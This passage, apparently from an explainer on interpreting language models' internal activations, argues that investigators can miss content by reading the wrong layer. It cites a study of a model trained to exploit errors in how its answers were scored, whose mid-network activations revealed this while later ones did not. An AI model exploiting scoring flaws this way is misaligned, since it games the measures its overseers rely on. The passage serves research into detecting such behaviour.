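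An investigator may fail to find any content because they looked in the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the scoring of its answers. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned those errors, but descriptions from two-thirds of the way through did not. Similarly, if the investigator had read only the later layer of the model that wrote "tidal", they might have missed the cycle.
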